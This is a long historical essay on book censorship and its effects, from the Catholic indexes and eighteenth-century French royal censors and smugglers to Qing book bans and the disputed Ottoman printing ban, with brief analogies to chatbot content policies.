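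Before the Paris index of 1544, a given city had a 2.3 per cent chance of printing a given banned author in a given decade. The index cut that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Most lists had larger effects inside the issuing state than outside it, as one would expect if enforcement depended on rulers. The evidence that Rome's 1559 Index had an effect is weaker. Banned authors became somewhat less likely to be printed at all, but the number of their editions did not fall by a statistically reliable amount. Before the Index, they had also been slightly more popular with printers than the comparison authors, so the two groups were not perfectly matched.

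Venetian printers published fewer works by writers on the city's 1549 list in the following decade, even though the government never enforced it. They may have taken the list as a warning. They may also have been reacting to the Paris and Louvain lists, which named many of the same people, or to the defeat of the Protestant princes.

Becker and colleagues also found that cities in the Holy Roman Empire that printed more banned books attracted more famous people, and that European cities that defied the indexes grew faster. These are correlations, and a rich, tolerant city might draw scholars and print banned books without either causing the other. The paper's printed formula for the growth result also subtracts the later share of banned books from the earlier one, which would reverse the finding unless the order is a mistake.

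Comino and colleagues studied 27 Venetian family publishers that were active both before 1540 and after 1575. They compared the 18 that had published at least one book between 1520 and 1547 that a censor later listed with the other nine. These 18 exposed firms could hardly have foreseen the change of policy in 1547. The two groups' output followed similar trends until 1559. Afterwards, the exposed firms issued 6.6 fewer new editions a year than the 13.5 expected if they had followed the same trend as the others, a shortfall of 49 per cent.

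Comino and colleagues compared both groups with German and Swiss publishers and found that about half of that gap arose because the other firms grew. So the exposed firms' output fell by roughly three editions a year. The three largest publishers of 1537–46 were all exposed, and the three largest of 1578–87 were all unexposed.

Listed books made up only about 3.5 per cent of the exposed firms' earlier output, so the loss of those titles cannot explain such a fall. When Comino and colleagues left listed books out of the count, the result barely changed. Literature in Italian and its dialects fell most, and exposed firms became less likely to publish living literary authors whom no censor had listed. Firms with editors and contacts in one field may have found it hard to move to another. Printers may also have delayed investing because they could not predict the next ban, and authors and customers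 may have avoided publishers with a bad name. The data cannot separate these explanations. The fall was about as large for firms with one listed book as for firms with many, which fits damage to reputation better than lost titles.

The sample is small and comes from one city. It relies on a catalogue of books that survive in at least one copy, so it may undercount works that censors destroyed. It also excludes, by design, firms that closed before 1575. In a wider sample that includes them, exposed publishers lasted 38 years less than others on average, and the number of publishers entering the trade each year rose from 5.5 to 7 after 1559. The Index therefore helped determine which firms published Venice's books, but did not stop the city from printing.

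### An estimate of lost scholarship

Blasutto and de la Croix tried to measure how much scholarship censorship prevented in Italy. They gathered data on nearly 3,000 published members of Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750 and counted each one's publications, including later editions, in a worldwide library catalogue. The median Italian scholar had 93 publications in 1470–1539 and 27 in 1680–1749, while the British median rose from 77 to 137. Authors on the Index were at first far more productive than other scholars, but this gap narrowed.

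To find out how much of the decline came from censorship, Blasutto and de la Croix built a structural model. This is a set of equations for how people behave, whose unknown quantities researchers adjust until the output resembles the data. In this one, each generation reads the books it can find, keeps the best ideas and adds its own. Books are either conformist or non-conformist, and printers choose which kind to produce. The Church removes a fraction of the non-conformist books, written β. If the odds are the share of non-conformist authors divided by the share of conformist ones, the model's central equation reduces to:

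odds in the next period = (1 − β) × (odds in this period)²

The odds are squared because a lead feeds on itself. When one kind of book is more common, people read more of it, the next generation improves it further, and more printers take it up. The best fit gave a β of 18 per cent. Starting from a share of 51.5 per cent, which rounds to the published 52, the equation gives these shares of non-conformist authors:

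| Period | Without censorship | With 18 per cent censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% |
| 1540–1609 | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 56% | 41% |
| 1680–1749 | 62% | 29% |

The model also implies that without censorship, the average logarithm of publications per scholar in the last period would have been 6.0 instead of 4.2. That is an increase of 43 per cent in the logarithm, or roughly six times as many publications. About half of the loss came from the removal of books that later scholars could have learned from, and the other half from a shift towards safe subjects. Holding Italian incomes steady would have raised the average logarithm by only 12 per cent.

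A model of this kind can show the consequences of its assumptions about behaviour and divide an effect between causes that no archive records separately, but it cannot show that the assumptions are right. Nobody counted the non-conformist scholars of Renaissance Italy, so Blasutto and de la Croix inferred their 52 per cent share from the share of scholars with a work on the Index, which peaked at 11 per cent. The squared odds also allow no stable mix, so in the long run one kind of book always drives out the other. Italy's estimated starting point was just above the 50 per cent at which the direction changes, so a modest rate of censorship could reverse the trend.

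Some evidence supports the model. With censorship set to zero and a lower starting stock of knowledge, it reproduced the rise of British scholarship fairly well. Different assumptions and samples gave losses of between 27 and 59 per cent on the logarithmic scale. But the model includes few other causes of decline and attributes whatever they don't explain to censorship, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

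### How much the Index mattered

Historians have long disagreed about how much effect the Inquisition had. Comino and colleagues name Defourneaux and Henry Kamen among those who think its effects were limited, and Fragnito among those who think they were profound. Several facts favour the sceptics. France and most of Germany never accepted the Roman list, physicians could get licences to read banned books, and smugglers brought books into Venice. Comino and colleagues also found more than nine in ten of the listed books in a catalogue that records only works with a surviving copy. In mathematics, the historian Amir Alexander has argued that Jesuit opposition to infinitely small quantities could have prevented calculus, but the mathematician Judith Grabiner replied that the subject had too much momentum for philosophical objections to stop it.

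Becker and colleagues found almost no change in printing in Spain after the Spanish index of 1551. They think the Inquisition, active since 1478, had already kept forbidden books off Spanish presses, and works by leading Protestant reformers had indeed hardly ever been printed there. The finding could also mean that the index had no effect.

The two camps are partly talking about different readers. The Index could keep a book from most of the public even when copies survived. A banned book in a licensed physician's library was available to him and his colleagues, but not to a shopkeeper who read only Italian. Paul Grendler, a historian of the Venetian press, concluded that the authorities had kept Protestant literature from "all but a few Italians".

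### Books that authors held back

In an interview with UChicago News, the historian Ada Palmer argues that the Inquisition concentrated on labelling books, controlling who could read them and spreading fear of its authority, and seldom aimed to destroy them. She concludes that most censorship is self-censorship, and that authorities deliberately encourage most of this self-censorship.

Her example is the condemnation of Galileo in 1633 for teaching that the earth moves. If the Inquisition wanted to suppress his ideas, it failed. But the news frightened the French philosopher René Descartes, even though he was living in the Dutch Republic, where the Inquisition had no power over him. He had just finished a radical treatise, which he decided not to publish and later revised heavily to make it more orthodox.

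The penalties were uneven. Giordano Bruno died at the stake in 1600, while the poet John Barclay, whom the Church put on the Index in 1608, moved to Rome eight years later at the pope's invitation. Vague rules and rare but severe punishments give careful people a reason to avoid more than the rules forbid. Rossi, the physician who expurgated other people's books, eventually crossed out passages in his own manuscripts. Chinese chatbot developers also face this pressure.

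Palmer's claim about "most" censorship is impossible to check because nobody can count the books that authors decided not to write. Intention is also hard to prove, because Galileo's condemnation would have frightened Descartes even if the judges meant only to silence Galileo. Even individual cases can be ambiguous. Blasutto and de la Croix mention Michelangelo Ricci, a capable Roman mathematician who gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it. He may have been avoiding trouble or pursuing a career in the Church, which later made him a cardinal.

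## Royal censors and smuggled books in eighteenth-century France

France never accepted the Roman Index as law, and its kings built their own system for approving books. Until 1789, a publisher who wanted to print a book legally had to submit the manuscript to a royal censor. The Crown gave its approval in several grades, so officials could let a book circulate without endorsing it. Many publishers avoided the censors by printing abroad and smuggling the books in. In *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, the historian Simon Burrows finds it plausible that half the books sold in France in the twenty years before the Revolution were in some way illegal, although most of these were pirated copies of harmless works.

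### Grades of approval

The highest grade was the privilege, which in France also served as the king's public recommendation of a book. The historian Robert Darnton (2016), in *Censores em ação*, cites a 1722 book of travels in the Caribbean that opened with the approvals of four censors. One, a theologian, wrote that he could not put it down. Darnton compares such a book to the jam that British firms sell by royal warrant.

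Because approval was a form of praise, censors turned down bad books as well as dangerous ones. One rejected an almanac for its feeble prose, and another rejected a mathematics manual for explaining its problems too briefly. That standard would have made most of the literature of the day illegal, so officials invented lesser permissions. *Publishing and Cultural Politics in Revolutionary Paris, 1789–1810* (Hesse 1991) describes the grades of permission in use by the end of the century.

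| Grade | What it meant for the publisher |
|---|---|
| Privilege | an exclusive right, usually for ten to twenty years, or in perpetuity if the author held it |
| Simple permission | legal authority to print one edition, with no exclusive right |
| Tacit permission | leave to sell the book discreetly, which officials could withdraw if anyone denounced it |
| Toleration | no permission, but officials would look away for as long as they chose |
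| Prohibition | seizure of the book, a fine, and possibly arrest or banishment |

A censor still had to read a book before it could receive tacit permission, but his name did not appear in the book. The title page often gave a false foreign place of publication. Tacit permissions became common under C. G. de Lamoignon de Malesherbes, who directed the book trade from 1750 to 1763. He later wrote that anyone who read only books the government had openly approved would have been almost a century behind his contemporaries. Burrows cites a count of 3,663 editions with tacit permission from the last two decades before the Revolution. A French reader holding one of these editions could not tell whether any official had read it, whereas English readers in 1665 could see which official had licensed a book.

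### The censors at work

France had about ten royal censors in 1660, 60 in 1700, 70 in 1750, 120 in 1760 and nearly 180 in 1789, by Darnton's figures. The bookseller Mollat, describing a biographical dictionary of the censors, gives a total of 367 for the years 1742 to 1789. In 1764, one of the 128 censors earned 600 livres a year, 33 earned 400 and the other 94 earned nothing. Most were professors, doctors, lawyers or clergymen who hoped the title would win them a patron or a better post. Some, such as the philosopher Condillac, were Enlightenment writers.

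In Paris, a manuscript went first to the booksellers' guild, which passed it to the Administration of the Book Trade, a branch of the chancellery. The director chose a censor who knew the subject. The censor initialled each page he approved and sent the director a confidential report recommending a privilege, a tacit permission or a refusal. He could later compare the printed proofs with the initialled pages to check that nobody had added anything.

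This check could fail. In 1751 the novelist Mouhy wanted quick approval for a collection of essays. He persuaded a duke to accept the dedication and a marshal of France to write on his behalf, so Malesherbes chose a sympathetic censor, the playwright Moncrif. Mouhy talked Moncrif into releasing the first pages before he had read the rest. Moncrif then received a finished book instead of proofs. It contained passages he had never seen, some of which would have offended his colleagues in the Académie française. Moncrif went to the bookshops, tore out the worst page, and made Mouhy replace it in the remaining copies.

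Connections could also block a harmless book. In 1753 the lawyer Poncet de la Grave submitted a plan for improving the public spaces of Paris. The marquis de Marigny, who ran the king's building projects and had ideas of his own, refused the dedication. According to Poncet, Moncrif thought the manuscript deserved approval but would not risk offending Marigny. The book came out a year later with only a tacit permission, and hardly anyone noticed it.

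### Censors as collaborators

Raymond Birn, a historian of the censors, argues that they did more to help the Enlightenment than to obstruct it. Stanford University Press' *Royal Censorship of Books in Eighteenth-Century France*, a summary of his book, explains that the Church, the police and the parlements (high courts) could all condemn a book after publication. A censor who had asked for changes and then approved the text gave its author and publisher some protection against them. Birn concludes that flexible permissions let many books circulate that a stricter system would have stopped. Collège de France's *Publication of La censure royale des livres dans la France des Lumières* puts his case more strongly, calling censorship "less the enemy than the ally of the Enlightenment".

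The censors' reports partly support this. Birn's *Royal Book Censorship on the Eve of Revolution* describes the review of a manuscript that Charles-François Bouche, a lawyer from Provence, submitted in 1788. Bouche argued that nobles and clergy should pay tax on their land in proportion to its value. The censor, Cadet de Saineville, sympathised but feared that powerful people would take the book as a declaration of war. He toned down some sentences and cut a claim that the king could take back noble estates. He then wrote a qualified approval, which let the public discuss the book without committing the government to its argument. The keeper of the seals, the minister in charge of the book trade, accepted this approach.

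Officials also sought second opinions. When a censor rejected a new edition of the philosopher Condorcet's essay against slavery in 1788, they sent it to another censor, Jean-Baptiste Artaud. He recommended a tacit permission, partly because he thought no writer, however eloquent, could outweigh the planters' financial interests.

These reports date from a year when the Crown was looking for ideas on reform, so they probably show the censors at their most tolerant. They also concern only authors willing to submit their work, and Bouche had to drop one of his boldest claims to get into print. Darnton agrees that authors and censors came from the same circles and often worked together, but he does not doubt that the censors were defending the Church and the king. Helping an author publish a milder book also protected the Church and the king.

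### The *Encyclopédie*

The *Encyclopédie* was a reference work in 17 volumes of text and 11 of plates, edited by Denis Diderot and, for its first years, the mathematician Jean d'Alembert. The first volume appeared in 1751 under a royal privilege, but later volumes carried a false Swiss address. In February 1752, after theologians accused a contributor of heresy, the king's council banned the first two volumes but left the privilege in place. The third volume came out the next year, after theologians had checked it more closely.

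The second, more serious crisis began in 1758, when the philosopher Helvétius published *De l'esprit*, a materialist book that a royal censor had approved. The scandal spread to the *Encyclopédie*. The Parlement of Paris stopped its sale early in 1759, and in March the royal council revoked its privilege.

Malesherbes was responsible for enforcing such orders, but he protected the project. *Censors at Work* (W. W. Norton, 2015) recounts that he hid its papers in his own town house. Diderot's daughter later wrote that Malesherbes had warned her father of a coming search and, when Diderot said he had no time to move everything, offered to take the papers himself. Historians have variously dated the episode to 1752 and 1759. Malesherbes sympathised with the editors and also had a commercial reason to help them, because a French ban would have handed a very profitable book to foreign publishers.

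In 1759 the royal council banned the Encyclopédie and ordered its publishers to refund part of the subscribers' money. In September the publishers obtained a new privilege for the volumes of plates, which they could offer subscribers instead of refunds. Officials also let printers in Paris go on producing the text. The last ten volumes of text appeared together in 1765–66, with a title page naming Samuel Fauche, a real bookseller in Neuchâtel, as the publisher.

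In November 1764, Diderot looked up one of his own articles in the printed sheets and discovered that André-François Le Breton, the printer and leading publisher, had also been censoring the work. With the help of his foreman, Le Breton had removed or softened passages on religion and politics after Diderot had corrected and approved the proofs. By the time Diderot found out, most of the text was in print and Le Breton had destroyed the manuscripts, so Diderot could not restore what was missing. He sent Le Breton a furious letter, but finished the work. Scholars published many of the lost passages in 1947 from a surviving volume of proofs.

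Le Breton made these cuts without any official order, because he had a fortune invested in the book and feared another ban. In 1766 he did spend about a week in the Bastille for distributing copies at Versailles. Even the editor had missed the unmarked cuts, and subscribers had no reason to suspect them. A company that quietly trains its chatbot to avoid a subject, for fear of what a government might do, is in much the same position as Le Breton.

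### How a forbidden book reached its reader

An older way to avoid the censor was to have copyists reproduce dangerous works by hand for small circles of readers. Jean Meslier, a village priest who died in 1729, left a long attack on religion that circulated this way until Voltaire published an abridged version in 1762. Copying was slow and expensive, so writers needed foreign presses to reach more readers.

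Those presses stood in an arc around France, from Amsterdam and Brussels through the Rhineland and Switzerland to Avignon, which belonged to the pope. They supplied French readers with books that French censors could not stop from being printed, and open-weight models now play a similar role for users of restricted chatbots. The best-documented firm is the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, or STN, founded in 1769 in a Swiss principality that belonged to the king of Prussia. Its archive holds more than 50,000 letters, according to The New York Review of Books.

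An STN book travelled to France in several stages.

1. **Printing and exchange.** The STN printed some books itself and swapped sheets with firms in Lausanne, Berne and Geneva, so that each could offer a longer list.
2. **A false imprint.** The title page of a dangerous book named another city, often London, or an invented publisher. Since books with tacit permission also carried foreign addresses, an inspector could not identify a banned one from the address alone.
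3. **A discreet order.** Booksellers asked for "philosophical books", a trade term that covered pornography and political scandal as well as philosophy. In Lyon, the widow Baritel ordered "Portraits des Chartreux" when she wanted a pornographic novel about the porter of a monastery. Darnton blames loose spelling, though an innocent title would also have been useful if an official had opened the letter.
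4. **The border.** Workers packed the unbound sheets in 50-pound bales among harmless ones, as History Today's *‘A Literary Tour de France’ by Robert Darnton review* describes, and porters carried them over mountain passes. Smugglers sold "insurance", charging a percentage of the value in return for guaranteeing delivery.
5. **Inspection.** Crates that took the main roads went under customs seal to a booksellers' guild, where its officers and a royal inspector were supposed to open them. Some of these men took bribes, and some guild officers were booksellers who dealt in smuggled books themselves.
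6. **Sale.** The bookseller had the sheets bound, or left that to the buyer, and sold the book "under the cloak".

### The dispute over scale

Historians have used the STN's papers to estimate what the French read illegally. Darnton worked mainly from French booksellers' order letters. FBTEE's *Project design notes* (2012) records that he counted orders for 28,212 copies of 457 clandestine works. Louis-Sébastien Mercier's *L'An 2440*, a novel about a reformed future, and a scandalous life of Madame du Barry, the mistress of Louis XV, were near the top of his list. Darnton argued that such books wore away respect for the monarchy before the Revolution.

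Burrows, Mark Curran and their colleagues instead used the STN's account books to build a database, *The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe* (FBTEE), that records only books known to have been shipped. It covers 413,000 copies of about 4,000 editions, sent to 2,895 clients between 1769 and 1794. The results made them doubt that the orders Darnton studied reflected French demand in general.

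The orders may not have been a free expression of taste. Experienced dealers mostly ordered what they saw in the STN's catalogues, and a few orders were for books that nobody ever printed, including pamphlets against Marie-Antoinette. The STN's stock was also mostly local. Burrows (2023), in *The Most Popular Authors of Enlightenment France*, reports that two-thirds of the books it sold were its own editions. Curran (2013), in *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*, reports that over 90 per cent came from its own presses or elsewhere in French-speaking Switzerland. Both historians also found that the trade shrank over time. The STN sold 13,601 copies of Voltaire's works in the 1770s and only 1,954 in the 1780s, a change that Darnton's single table for the whole period could not show.

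Burrows disagrees with Darnton most about which books made up the illegal trade. He estimates that just under three million "libertine" (freethinking, obscene or scandalous) books entered circulation in France in the twenty years before the Revolution. That was about 10 per cent of the illegal and semi-legal trade, and at most 5 per cent of all books. More than three-quarters of the illegal books were pirated editions of permitted works, many of them religious. In 1778 inspectors in Besançon, a town of 32,000 people, found 18,730 pirated copies of a single prayer manual, *L'Ange conducteur*.

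Darnton (2012) responded to the project in *Review of The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe, 1769-1794*, when the database appeared and before Burrows had published these estimates. He praised the work and conceded that the STN's alliances had not extended far beyond Switzerland. But he had claimed to measure only the trade in forbidden books, and had limited his count to steady French customers and checked it against police raids, customs seizures and catalogues of banned books. He argued that the project's sales figures were less representative than his own, because many clients had bought once and never returned, while others were wholesalers who sent the books on to places that nobody can now trace.

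Darnton's best example was the database's overall bestseller, a 72-page pamphlet about a Genevan court case. The STN had printed 16,787 copies at the request of one of the parties. None of the ten best-selling titles was by a famous Enlightenment philosopher. Darnton also defended the use of orders, since they show what booksellers wanted even when the STN could not supply it.

The account books are the better evidence of what the STN delivered. The orders are some evidence of what its regular customers hoped to sell, though the catalogues influenced what they asked for. Neither source can establish the size of the whole trade. Burrows's totals draw on wider records but involve a good deal of extrapolation. For instance, the inspectors' reports on pirated books survive for only eight of the twenty guild districts. His estimate weakens the idea that scandalous books flooded France, but it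 does not show that they had little influence. Three million copies in twenty years was still a large number for a country of about 28 million people, many of whom could not read.

### What evasion cost

The illegal trade could lower prices as well as raise them. Pirated editions of permitted books were cheap because foreign printers paid nothing to the French owner of the privilege. Each smuggler and bribed official added to the cost of forbidden books. Diderot complained in 1763 that a harsh ban raised both the price of a book and the public's desire to read it.

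Delays could be long. In 1772 a customer named Desbordes asked for two attacks on Christianity by the atheist Baron d'Holbach. Curran found that the STN did not trade in either until after 1775, when Genevan editions became available. The firm often had only a few copies of other publishers' books and could not meet a second order. Darnton's review lists complaints from booksellers about defective copies, high transport costs and parcels containing books they had not ordered. Pierre Desauges, a regular customer who handled more of the STN's books than most Paris dealers, probably spied for the police and helped them seize its shipments.

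Readers who had money and a trusted bookseller in a large town could therefore get most forbidden books eventually. Others depended on what reached the local shop, and a late or missing book was effectively banned for someone who needed it at the time.

### Whether a leaky system was a weak one

The government could reduce the illegal trade when it chose to. In August 1777 it offered an amnesty for pirated books already in the shops, which became legal once inspectors stamped them. It also began granting simple permissions for popular works whose privileges had expired, which gave provincial printers a lawful alternative to piracy. In June 1783 the foreign minister, Vergennes, ordered that all imported books go to the Paris guild for inspection, whatever their destination. A crate from Neuchâtel to Lyon now had to go through Paris, where the guild had a commercial interest in seizing its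 competitors' books. The order almost closed the French market to Swiss publishers, and the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN) suspended payments to its creditors in 1784, though it had other troubles too.

Curran notices a tension in Darnton's earlier work, which describes both daring smugglers in the mountains and a trade that French officials could ruin by changing a rule. The likeliest explanation is that porters could keep a small supply of valuable books moving, but a publisher needed the main roads, and so the cooperation of officials, to sell in bulk. Much of the smugglers' apparent success therefore depended on the government's tolerance.

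Tolerance let officials know about many of the books in circulation, withdraw a tacit permission after a scandal, and avoid having to defend the contents. But it weakened the Crown's authority, since readers learned to look for new ideas in books without the king's approval. Hesse describes official publishing in Paris as dominated by the religious and classical works of the previous century.

The system broke down along with the government that ran it. In July 1788 Louis XVI's chief minister asked educated people for their views on how to convene the Estates-General, a representative assembly that had not met since 1614. Between May 1788 and January 1789 more than 1,500 titles appeared, many without any censor's approval. In December 1788 the keeper of the seals appointed a censor just for works on the Estates-General. One of the first pamphlets this censor rejected was in print within weeks.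 Provincial inspectors resigned or admitted defeat, and by the end of July 1789 the director of the book trade had abandoned his post. On 26 August the new National Assembly declared that every citizen could write and print freely. Anyone could now legally publish the forbidden classics of the Enlightenment, but Hesse found that they soon went out of print because buyers wanted novels and amusements.

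## Book control in the Qing and Ottoman empires

French readers could get forbidden books because printers in Switzerland and the Netherlands worked outside the French king's control. Foreign presses were less of a threat to the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1911. Japan and Korea also printed books in Chinese, but the Qing ruled most of the people who could read them. If book control lasts longer where a single authority covers most of the market, it should have lasted in China. Muslims in the Ottoman Empire printed almost nothing before the 1720s, but historians now doubt that a ban was the reason, so the empire is a weaker test of this idea than it first appears.

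### The emperor's library

In 1772 the Qianlong Emperor told provincial officials to search the country for valuable books. The search grew into the *Siku quanshu*, or Complete Library of the Four Treasuries, named after the traditional divisions of Chinese learning: classics, history, philosophy and literature. Chengzhi Wang reports in *Badly Wanted, but Not for Reading* (2007) that the emperor assigned 362 officials to the project. Editors decided whether to copy a book in full, describe it in a catalogue without copying it, or condemn it. They also altered passages in some of the books they kept. Copyists wrote out seven sets by hand, each of about 36,000 volumes, and three of these went to southern cities for scholars to consult. Officials used the same search to fill the library and to find books to burn, much as an AI developer gathers text from the web and then decides what to filter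 out.

Historians disagree about the numbers. Liguan Wang's *The Formation and Evolution of Book Censorship in the Qing Dynasty* (2024) uses the counts from R. Kent Guy's 1987 history of the project. Taiwan Review's *The Literary Way to Retribution* (1986) and Bai, Jia and Yang's *Knowledge Suppression and Resilience under Censorship* (2024) give different totals.

| Count | Copied in full | Catalogued only | Banned or destroyed |
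|---|---|---|---|
| Guy, in Liguan Wang | 3,593 | about 7,100 | over 2,400, and 400–500 altered |
| Chengzhi Wang | 3,461 | 6,793 | about 3,000 |
| Taiwan Review | 3,747 | over 6,800 | 2,931 |
| Bai and colleagues | about 3,500 | about 6,700 | 3,102 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the lists of banned books. The official lists may be incomplete, so Bai and colleagues combined them with catalogues that later historians compiled, which helps explain why their total is the highest. Chengzhi Wang's figure of 13,254 titles collected is exactly the sum of 3,461, 6,793 and 3,000, so it probably includes a rounded estimate. On any of these counts, the editors banned at least two titles for every three they copied.

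Historians also disagree about the project's purpose. L. C. Goodrich, writing in 1935, treated all of it as a censorship campaign. Guy saw it as mainly a work of scholarship that coincided with a largely separate hunt for dangerous books. The order of events favours Guy, since the emperor had asked for rare books as early as 1741 and did not demand a search for offensive ones until 1773–74. But the hunt then used the same provincial officials and collecting offices, so a book owner in 1775 would have had trouble telling the two apart.

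The Qing emperors were Manchus from the north-east who had conquered a mostly Han Chinese population, and they worried about books that questioned their right to rule. Okamoto's *The Situation of Chinese Censorship under Emperor Yongzheng* notes that more than 90 per cent of the banned books dated from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, when the Ming dynasty declined and the Manchus replaced it.

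### Making people hand over their books

Provincial governors at first sent little to the capital. The emperor guessed that they and the owners feared punishment if a book turned out to contain something offensive, and in 1773 he promised not to blame anyone for owning such a book. The next year he complained that the provinces had reported more than 10,000 titles without finding a single offensive one, which he refused to believe.

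In Liguan Wang's account, provincial officials then collected suspect books and the wooden blocks used to print them, and sent both to the Grand Council, the emperor's senior advisers. The council destroyed what it judged offensive and sent the titles to every province so that officials could look for other copies. Late in 1776 Haicheng, the governor of Jiangxi, sent in more than 8,000 scrolls after offering owners and booksellers double the market price. The emperor used this to shame the governors of Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where he expected to find far more.

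In response, Sanbao, the governor of Zhejiang, sent unemployed education officials back to their home districts to buy books from relatives and friends. Those who collected the most would get posts first. Between April and July 1777 his province sent in 1,319 books. The payments also created a trade in banned books. A pedlar named Xu Jingguo toured towns and villages buying them, and sold fifteen volumes to a collecting office for one and a half ounces of silver.

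Most people who surrendered books came to no harm, but a few cases ended in execution. Historians call these prosecutions for writing the literary inquisition. Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, count 86 of them between 1661 and 1788. The emperor made the final decision, which nobody could predict. The authorities persecuted one man for a verse asking why the clear wind turned the pages of his book when it could not read, because the word for "clear" was also the dynasty's name. Another man accused over the phrase "clear wind" escaped when the emperor changed his mind, saying that poets often used it.

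People also feared keeping banned books at home. In 1757 Peng Chuanwu, arrested during a case against his father, said in his confession that his copy of the novel *Water Margin* had been burned in the stove because it was banned. The emperor punished even the library's own editors. In 1787 he learned of errors in the finished sets, including anti-Manchu passages that the editors had missed. According to Taiwan Review, he made the chief editor, Ji Yun, pay for corrections, and stripped the chief collator, Lufei Chi, of his rank and most of his property. Because editors were punished for what they let through and not for what they removed, they had a strong incentive to cut too much.

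### What survived

Of the 3,102 banned works that Bai and colleagues identified, 1,783 (57 per cent) still exist. In Venice, Comino and colleagues traced more than nine in ten of the books on the Roman lists. The difference is consistent with the Qing having more control over its book market, but wars in China also destroyed many books that nobody had banned. War destroyed three of the seven sets of the emperor's own library and badly damaged a fourth, so the library survived no better than the books he banned.

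Many banned books survived partly because Chinese publishing was dispersed, a point Bai and colleagues take from the historian Timothy Brook. Most Chinese printers carved each page into a wooden block instead of setting movable type. This took more labour but little money to start, so publishers were small and scattered. The Qing therefore had no small group of printers to control, whereas England could cap the number of its master printers.

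Liguan Wang gives the example of Sibao, a group of villages in the mountains of western Fujian. One firm there, Xiangshan Tang, had 12 banned books among its 77 titles. The Zou and Ma families, who ran the book trade, had produced at least 13 holders of higher examination degrees, so they belonged to the local elite on whom officials relied to find banned books. In 1782 the governor of Fujian reported that his predecessor had found 93 banned books and 34 printing blocks in the county. Even so, a firm founded there around the turn of the century had 13 banned titles on a list of 103.

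Wang also argues that censorship helped Sibao grow by weakening publishers in the big cities. This is less convincing because by Wang's own figures the number of publishers in Nanjing had fallen from 94 under the Ming to 7 in the early Qing, long before the campaign of the 1770s.

### Seventy years of fewer books

Bai and colleagues measured how the bans affected later publishing. They sorted 161,007 titles from 1662 to 1949 into the 50 subject categories that Chinese librarians had used for centuries. For each category, they calculated the share of collected books that the editors had banned. This share averaged 12 per cent and was highest in subjects such as chronicle history and military strategy. They then compared publishing in heavily and lightly censored categories before and after 1773, using the difference-in-differences method that Becker and colleagues applied to the European indexes.

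The book categories had followed similar trends for eleven decades before the campaign. Between 1773 and 1839, each additional 16 percentage points of censorship in a category (one standard deviation) was associated with about 18 per cent fewer titles. Most of the decline came from books whose titles had little in common with those of banned works. The number of publishers active in a category also fell by 22 per cent for the same increase in censorship, as publishers left sensitive subjects or never entered them, without waiting for a ban.

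The gap closed after 1840. Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, foreign powers forced the government to open ports to their trade, and a huge civil war followed. Publishing in the censored subjects recovered first in these ports and elsewhere along the coast and the Yangtze, where government control weakened earliest. State publishers did not return to those subjects until the dynasty fell. In this case, control lasted about seventy years and faded when the state weakened.

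Ruixue Jia, who co-wrote the paper, said in UC San Diego's *Book bans cast a shadow, but also hold a silver lining* that censored ideas are not lost for good, because later generations write about them. But the paper also found that even among books published after 1840, authors who had lived between 1773 and 1839 remained under-represented in the censored subjects. Later writers who returned to a topic could not recover what those authors had chosen not to write.

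The estimate has two main weaknesses. It relies on a catalogue of surviving books, so some of the decline may reflect lost copies. Bai and colleagues found no link between a category's level of censorship and its share of missing editions, but they could check this only for works with at least one surviving copy. The method also measures the gap between subjects, not the total loss. The gap exaggerates the damage if authors moved from history to medicine, and understates it if fear discouraged writing on every subject.

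### Persecution and local life

Koyama and Xue (2015), in *The Literary Inquisition*, compared places where prosecutions happened with similar places and found that fewer people sat the civil service examinations after a persecution. In a later paper, Xue and Koyama followed China's prefectures (administrative districts) decade by decade from 1700 to 1830. After a prefecture's first case, its number of local charities, such as soup kitchens and orphanages, fell by an average of 38 per cent relative to prefectures that had not had a case. The gap widened for four decades and was still there in the early twentieth century. They interpret this as a loss of trust, since neighbours had learned that they could denounce one another.

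The argument depends on the timing of cases being close to random. The emperor's whims support this assumption, because his decision to drop a case could delay a prefecture's first prosecution by decades. The claims about modern China are weaker. Xue and Koyama found less trust today in the affected prefectures, and a literacy rate about 5 percentage points lower among people who grew up in the early twentieth century, when only about 15 per cent of people could read. To rule out other causes, they used each prefecture's distance from the old Manchu capital, on the assumption that distance affected modern outcomes only by making the Manchus more suspicious of people they rarely met. But southern prefectures were also farther from that capital, and southern China differs from the north in climate, trade and family organisation.

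These results are consistent with the recovery that Bai and colleagues found. Their study compared subjects across the whole country, so a revival of history publishing in Shanghai could close the gap even if a district that had lost its scholars stayed poorer as a result.

### The missing Ottoman ban

According to the familiar story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in the 1480s and Selim I repeated the ban in 1515. Muslims had to wait until 1727, when Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to open a press in Istanbul for Turkish books in Arabic script. The empire already had presses by then. Jewish printers published a Hebrew book in Istanbul in 1493, and another opened a press in Salonica in 1512.

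The historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story of the two bans to early modern Europe. In her view, it gave Europeans the explanation they were looking for of why the Ottomans did not print. Ottoman writers adopted the story in the nineteenth century, and historians made it standard in the twentieth. Schwartz concluded that the surviving sources "do not support the notion that the sultans banned printing" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, 2023).

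The early European reports are ambiguous. One, quoted in *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009), claims that the Turks would not print their scriptures because they thought printed scriptures would no longer be scriptures. This describes reluctance, which would make a ban unnecessary. The historian John-Paul Ghobrial, cited by Pearse, suggests that one supposed ban only stopped non-Muslims from printing in the language of their Muslim rulers. Schwartz's argument does not prove that no sultan ever issued a ban, but it leaves no good evidence that one did.

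Events after 1727 also count against the familiar story. In his decree, Ahmed listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would "become numerous". Yet Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of Turkish and Arabic printing in the empire to the following century. In London, by contrast, printing grew quickly once licensing ended. The comparison is imperfect, because London already had trained printers and a large book trade, and the sultan's permission did not cover religious books. Even so, if a ban had been holding back strong demand, printing should have grown faster once it ended.

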